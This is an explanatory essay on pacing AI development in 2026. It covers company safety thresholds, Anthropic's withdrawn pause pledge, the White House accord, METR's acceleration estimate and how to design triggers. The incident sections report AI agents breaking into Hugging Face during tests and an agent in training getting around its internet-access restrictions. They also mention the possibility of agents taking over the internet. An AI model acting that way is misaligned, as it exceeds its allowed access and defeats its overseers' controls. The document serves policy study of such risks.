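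AI might also help institutions keep up. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose speeding up AI applications that help people understand the world, such as forecasting tools, or negotiate and keep agreements. Developers could gather data and build the software around the models in advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that getting such tools even a few months earlier could be enormously useful. If progress were ten times faster than usual, a three-month head start would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress.

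MacAskill and Moorhouse don't want to prepare for everything now. Searching for drug candidates by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better. They give priority to problems that arrive before AI can solve them, and to opportunities that will close. Their list includes:

- giving civil servants secure access to the best AI models, and training them to use it
- spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries
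- deciding how AI should behave when its instructions conflict, for example if a president orders it to violate the constitution
- starting work on rights for digital minds and on who may claim resources in space
- agreeing to share power before anyone knows who will have it.

The last item depends on timing. Two countries in an even race might both prefer a guaranteed share of the benefits to a gamble on winning everything, but once one of them has won, it has little reason to share.

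### Predicting which technologies protect

People have often misjudged the effects of new technology. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet officials told Pyotr Ufimtsev that his research on surfaces that don't reflect radar had no significant military value, and censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop a stealth bomber.

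Sandberg replies that some cases are easier. Physicists knew from the difference in energy that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than chemical ones. People can also extrapolate from earlier versions of a technology, or watch its effects when it spreads slowly. He adds that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often agree on what would make it safer.

This argument works well for quantum-safe encryption, but it covers fewer of the technologies that people most want to classify as defensive or dangerous. Researchers have proposed self-spreading vaccines for wild animals, which could prevent outbreaks but also create new biological risks. Buterin is similarly sceptical of military defence, because weapons that protect one country may later be used in a very different war. Safety devices also depend on the people who use them. The American military resented the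 locks on its nuclear weapons and may have set the codes to all zeros.

### Defences with slow steps

Bostrom argued that superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period between the invention of self-replicating nanomachines and the deployment of defences, because it would speed up research on both. The effect depends on how much of the work on defences is research. If a risky technology and a protective one each need ten years of research, and the protective one also needs four years of trials, faster research would not shorten the trials.

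| Scenario | Risky technology arrives | Protection arrives | Years without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research at its old pace | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 |
| All research ten times as fast | Year 1 | Year 5 | 4 |
| Protective research also becomes instant | Year 1 | Year 4 | 3 |
| All research ten times as fast, trials take one year | Year 1 | Year 2 | 1 |

Speeding up all research leaves the gap at four years, during which the risky field makes as much progress as it used to make in 40. Even unlimited money for protective research would close only a quarter of the gap. A funder would do better to shorten the trials, for example by recruiting volunteers and building factories before a candidate vaccine exists.

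### Rivals and lone inventors

Delaying a technology usually requires cooperation from everyone who could develop it. Sandberg calls the difficulty the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a technology is harmful on balance, but each group that could release it has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.95^n

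This is 40% with ten groups and 92% with 50. Rivalry makes restraint even harder. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion.

Delaying a technology has sometimes worked. In 1995, countries agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in battle. Bans tend to succeed when few people want the technology, when it needs large and visible facilities, or when one authority can enforce them, and to fail when the technology is cheap, portable and in demand. After the United States restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, individual states funded the work themselves to stop researchers from moving abroad.

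A protective technology is more likely to be funded when several funders can each decide to support it. If each of ten funders independently has a 20% chance of recognising and supporting a good project, the chance that at least one does so is 89%. Competition between countries may also help, since a country that fears attack has a reason to adopt defences quickly. But one funder may not be able to pay for deploying an expensive defence, and proposals to fund protective research can meet opposition if the money comes out of another field's budget.

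### Speed without haste

Faster decisions could leave out the people they affect. Stirling (2016) defends precautionary assessment partly as a way to escape technocratic capture, in which a narrow group of experts and interests controls regulation. For example, an agency might save time by replacing a public consultation with an AI-written summary, but it might also learn less.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest doing much of the deliberation before a crisis by agreeing on a trigger, such as AI automating 50% of machine-learning researchers' labour, so that officials don't have to argue during the crisis about whether it has begun. This reduces the time pressure but not the ignorance that Collingridge described, because people would choose the trigger before they knew what they were facing. They would also have to agree on a definition of automation, as Anthropic's index showed.

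AI advisers could shorten the work without cutting out discussion, but only if decision-makers listen to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials already choose advisers largely for loyalty, acquaintance and shared ideology. Officials could likewise choose an AI that flatters them.

### What has been tried by late 2026

Investors and conference organisers have taken up the idea of defensive acceleration. Entrepreneur First, which funds new companies, created a def/acc programme that 80,000 Hours advertised with its interview with Buterin. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) closed a one-day summit that covered longevity and neurotechnology as well as biodefence and security. Because the label is so broad, it is difficult to count how much money has gone into defence.

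Encryption has gone further. The American standards agency NIST published its first three quantum-safe standards in August 2024. By October 2025, the internet company Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used quantum-safe key exchange. Adoption was quick because a few companies could update most browsers and servers. Replacing the digital signatures that prove a website's identity involves many more organisations and had barely begun.

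Sandbrink and colleagues use solar power to show that timing can be changed. Sandberg gives a 20% fall in the price of solar for each doubling of production. At that rate, a substitute that starts out ten times too expensive needs about ten doublings, or roughly 1,300 times as much cumulative production, to compete on price. Solar had decades of public support in which to achieve this, though it remains unproven that the extra production caused the fall in cost.

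Evidence on institutions is thinner. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that British financial companies raised about 15% more capital after entering a regulatory sandbox, but this doesn't show that regulators wrote better rules or wrote them sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted for a couple of months. But people could use the same persuasive ability to spread false beliefs.

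## Attempts to slow AI development in 2026

AI companies had adopted triggers of their own before MacAskill and Moorhouse proposed one for governments. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to put certain safeguards in place if one of its models reaches a specified dangerous capability, and to hold the model back until it has done so. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a promise, because it requires little action until a test reveals the capability. Several companies slowed parts of their work in 2026, but mostly because something had gone wrong rather than because a measurement had reached a set threshold.

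### Thresholds for automated research

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares if-then commitments to a "minimum viable product", the rough first version that a software company releases to learn from. He thinks methods for assessing AI risk could easily take decades to become as thorough as those of nuclear operators, so he wants companies to publish rough commitments early and keep revising them. This is sensible while nobody knows which safeguards work, but it also lets a company weaken a commitment once keeping it becomes expensive.

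Three leading companies have set thresholds for the use of AI in AI research. OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite that framework. Google DeepMind's thresholds are in its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | Threshold | Compression factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | 2 |
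| OpenAI, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | none given |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | 5 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates | none given |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | none given |

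OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development at the "Critical" level until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. One test for that level, progress at five times OpenAI's 2024 rate, would be slow to confirm. In four months at that pace, the company would make as much progress as in 20 months at its 2024 rate. The other test, a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier warning. Google DeepMind decides for itself what counts as "substantially".

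### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

In its first safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic pledged to stop developing a model if tests showed that the model had crossed a risk threshold and safeguards were inadequate. The company removed that pledge in February 2026. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Anthropic would no longer stop work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The company blamed the pace of AI progress and the lack of federal regulation, and said that policymakers had come to favour competitiveness and growth.

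The replacement policy relies on disclosure and internal review. Anthropic publishes a safety roadmap and reports on its overall risks every three to six months. Its chief executive, its board and others can veto large advances in capability. According to Zvi's review of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company can change any of this at any time, so outsiders mainly have to trust it. In an earlier post on the same policy, he argues that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them made future coordination harder. He also credits the old policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop their own frameworks, and lawmakers in California and New York to later require such frameworks.

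The argument for dropping the pledge is that one company's pause does little good if a less careful rival takes its place. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* makes a similar exception in its proposal for "development speed limits". A company would work out how fast it can advance safely and promise not to go faster, unless it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The word "demonstrably" matters because if two evenly matched companies could each decide for itself that the other was reckless, neither would ever have to slow down.

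### A letter from employees

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* says they wanted mechanisms for future coordination, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

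Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the letter's momentum to unsettling leaps in capability over the summer. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off cooperating, but each participant does better by defecting. Two rival labs that both slow down keep their relative positions and gain time for safety, but if only one slows down, it loses customers and researchers to the other.

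The letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace AI development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the American government could already require American companies to slow down, with almost no preparation. Recent events give that view some support. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities in it. The government could enforce these restrictions, which were responses to measured capabilities, but they applied to access to finished models. Slowing research inside companies in several countries at once would require inspections that nobody has yet set up.

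### Pauses after incidents

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI responded by pausing all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Anthropic, whose models had also attacked outside systems during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

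The companies chose the length and scope of these pauses themselves. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, but outsiders can't tell from an incident report whether a company has stopped a training run. The pauses also had limited effect on the market. Both companies kept releasing frontier models that autumn, as the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes, and said they meant to slow their work, not stop it.

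### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

On 12 September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry slow down. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was his view that a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He did not give a figure for the acceleration or say what measurement would show that the industry had slowed enough.

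Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help to do this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Evaluators come first because they could check whether companies kept the later agreements. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee.

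Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn about today's risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed the essay. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but would not change the feedback loop inside companies.

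Anthropic kept the first part of its promise, at least in form, by agreeing in October to have METR assess its models and safety practices. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, because both want to protect their intellectual property.

### The White House accord and the hotline with China

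President Trump rejected a slowdown, and on 29 September he and the heads of six companies instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that concern about AI safety and calls for regulation were rising, and that the White House apparently went in the other direction by endorsing a light approach.

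Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and tests. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. For now the accord is voluntary, though Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four measures limits the pace of development.

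A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed the channel. It could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack by the other. But each side chooses what to report through it, and it doesn't restrict what either may build.

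### What followed METR's findings

In November, METR added a measurement to the debate when it found a nearly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's broader range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. According to Zvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic did not immediately agree or disagree, but its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

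On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, having released two earlier that month. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and he didn't attribute it to crossing a threshold. Anthropic will assess its own progress in January and extend the delay if it is dissatisfied.

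Anthropic has also begun to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days and compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

How much such a wait slows research depends on how much the new model would have helped. During the wait, researchers carry on with the old model. If the new one would make them m times as fast, a wait of d days costs them

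d·(1 − 1/m)

days of progress at the new speed.

| Effect of the new model on research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days lost | 10 days lost | 15 days lost |
| Twice as fast | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days lost | 54 days lost | 81 days lost |

A waiting period would slow development only a little while AI contributes little to building new models, and would slow it more as that contribution grows. It would also limit the speed of a runaway loop. If each model had to wait before helping to build the next, a company could complete at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, which would be too many for people to study properly, or four to six with the longer waits.

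The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation. The others are risk assessments covering training and internal use, mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, embedded evaluators, and a power to block training or deployment when capabilities pass set limits and safeguards have not kept pace. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants a law as well as the accord because a single company that abandons its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

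### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code for complying with the Act also calls for independent evaluators in most cases. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers.

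These laws are easier to enforce than a corporate promise, but they let companies decide much of what they must comply with. SB 53 allows penalties for developers that break their published frameworks, but developers write those frameworks themselves. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main policy, and Zvi sees this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and another "for real". None of the three laws sets a maximum pace for AI development.

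Federal proposals have been harder to agree on. An executive order in June set up voluntary government testing of models before release, and the next day OpenAI published a blueprint for a national framework. According to Khan (2026) in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the blueprint would codify recent and pending state laws, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed and to leave companies liable for harm even if they comply.

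### The case against slowing down

Trump's main argument is competition with China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagreed with the call to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg implied that companies did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He later called the accord "a significant positive step". If every company would voluntarily hold back a dangerous model, a common limit would burden companies and add little safety. But that is a large assumption about companies under commercial pressure, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge is evidence against it.

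The argument about China is stronger than advocates of pacing sometimes admit. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, yet he wants an extra year or two. If the United States slowed by that much and China did not, the lead would disappear. He proposes widening the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. These measures would make a slowdown safer for the United States, but they also make Chinese cooperation less likely, which creates a difficulty for the third step of his plan. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

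Zvi thinks China would be much less able to advance the AI frontier than to follow it. If he is right, an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, because they would have less to copy. This is plausible, but testing it would require an American slowdown.

Delaying AI also causes deaths if AI would otherwise have prevented them. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. On a simple count of lives, delaying a cure for cancer by a year would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points. People who think the risk is substantial will readily accept that trade-off, but others won't, and no existing test can measure a change in risk that small. Delay would cause fewer deaths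 if clinical trials were already the bottleneck, since a better model would then only add to the backlog of untested drugs.

Some critics distrust the people who would set the limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when he proposed to slow it. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could shut down AI projects, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from newcomers. Amodei's proposals for independent testing and continued liability partly answer these objections, but companies that can pay for compliance would still have an advantage.

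Others consider pacing too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects even a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find that out.

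### What a trigger based on pace would need

METR's estimate shows why an agreed measure has to include a rule for uncertainty. Anthropic's threshold is a factor of two, and METR's best estimate was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A rule requiring action when the best estimate reaches two would not have been triggered, nor would one requiring near-certainty that the threshold had been reached. A rule requiring action unless the company can rule out a doubling would easily have been triggered. The evidence is likely to stay this uncertain, so who bears the burden of proof may matter more than where the threshold is set.

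The parties would also have to agree on a baseline, since METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. The measure should include unreleased models. Anthropic's estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it added newer models that only insiders could use.

Those figures depend on access that a company can currently refuse. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic says it redacted details that could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason not to publish them, but not to withhold them from a regulator. OpenAI argues in its blueprint that the federal government has secure computing facilities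 and access to classified intelligence that no company can match. Officials could examine the full data in such a facility and publish only whether the company had crossed the line. Every leading developer would have to take part, because otherwise a company could avoid the trigger by declining to measure.

The response also has to arrive in time. METR's investigation took 11 weeks, and the government's new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will double roughly once before that report is due, and three times in the year that a law might take to come into force.

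A slow response can still work if the trigger is set low enough. If a capability becomes dangerous at level D, doubles every T months, and the response takes R months, the trigger must be no higher than

D / 2^(R/T)

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete projects that take a person 160 hours, and governments need eight months to act. If the length of project AI can complete doubles every four months, the trigger should be set at 40 hours. But if AI research speeds up and the doubling time falls to two months, the trigger should have been set at 10 hours. A government that sets its trigger using today's pace will therefore act too late if progress speeds up, which is the situation the trigger is meant for.

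Acting faster would let regulators set a higher trigger, which would mean fewer false alarms. Amodei's waiting period would help because it would start automatically with each new frontier model, and an agency would only have to decide whether to extend it. Regulators would still need to define what counts as a new model, because a company that improved its system a little every week without announcing a successor might otherwise never have to wait.
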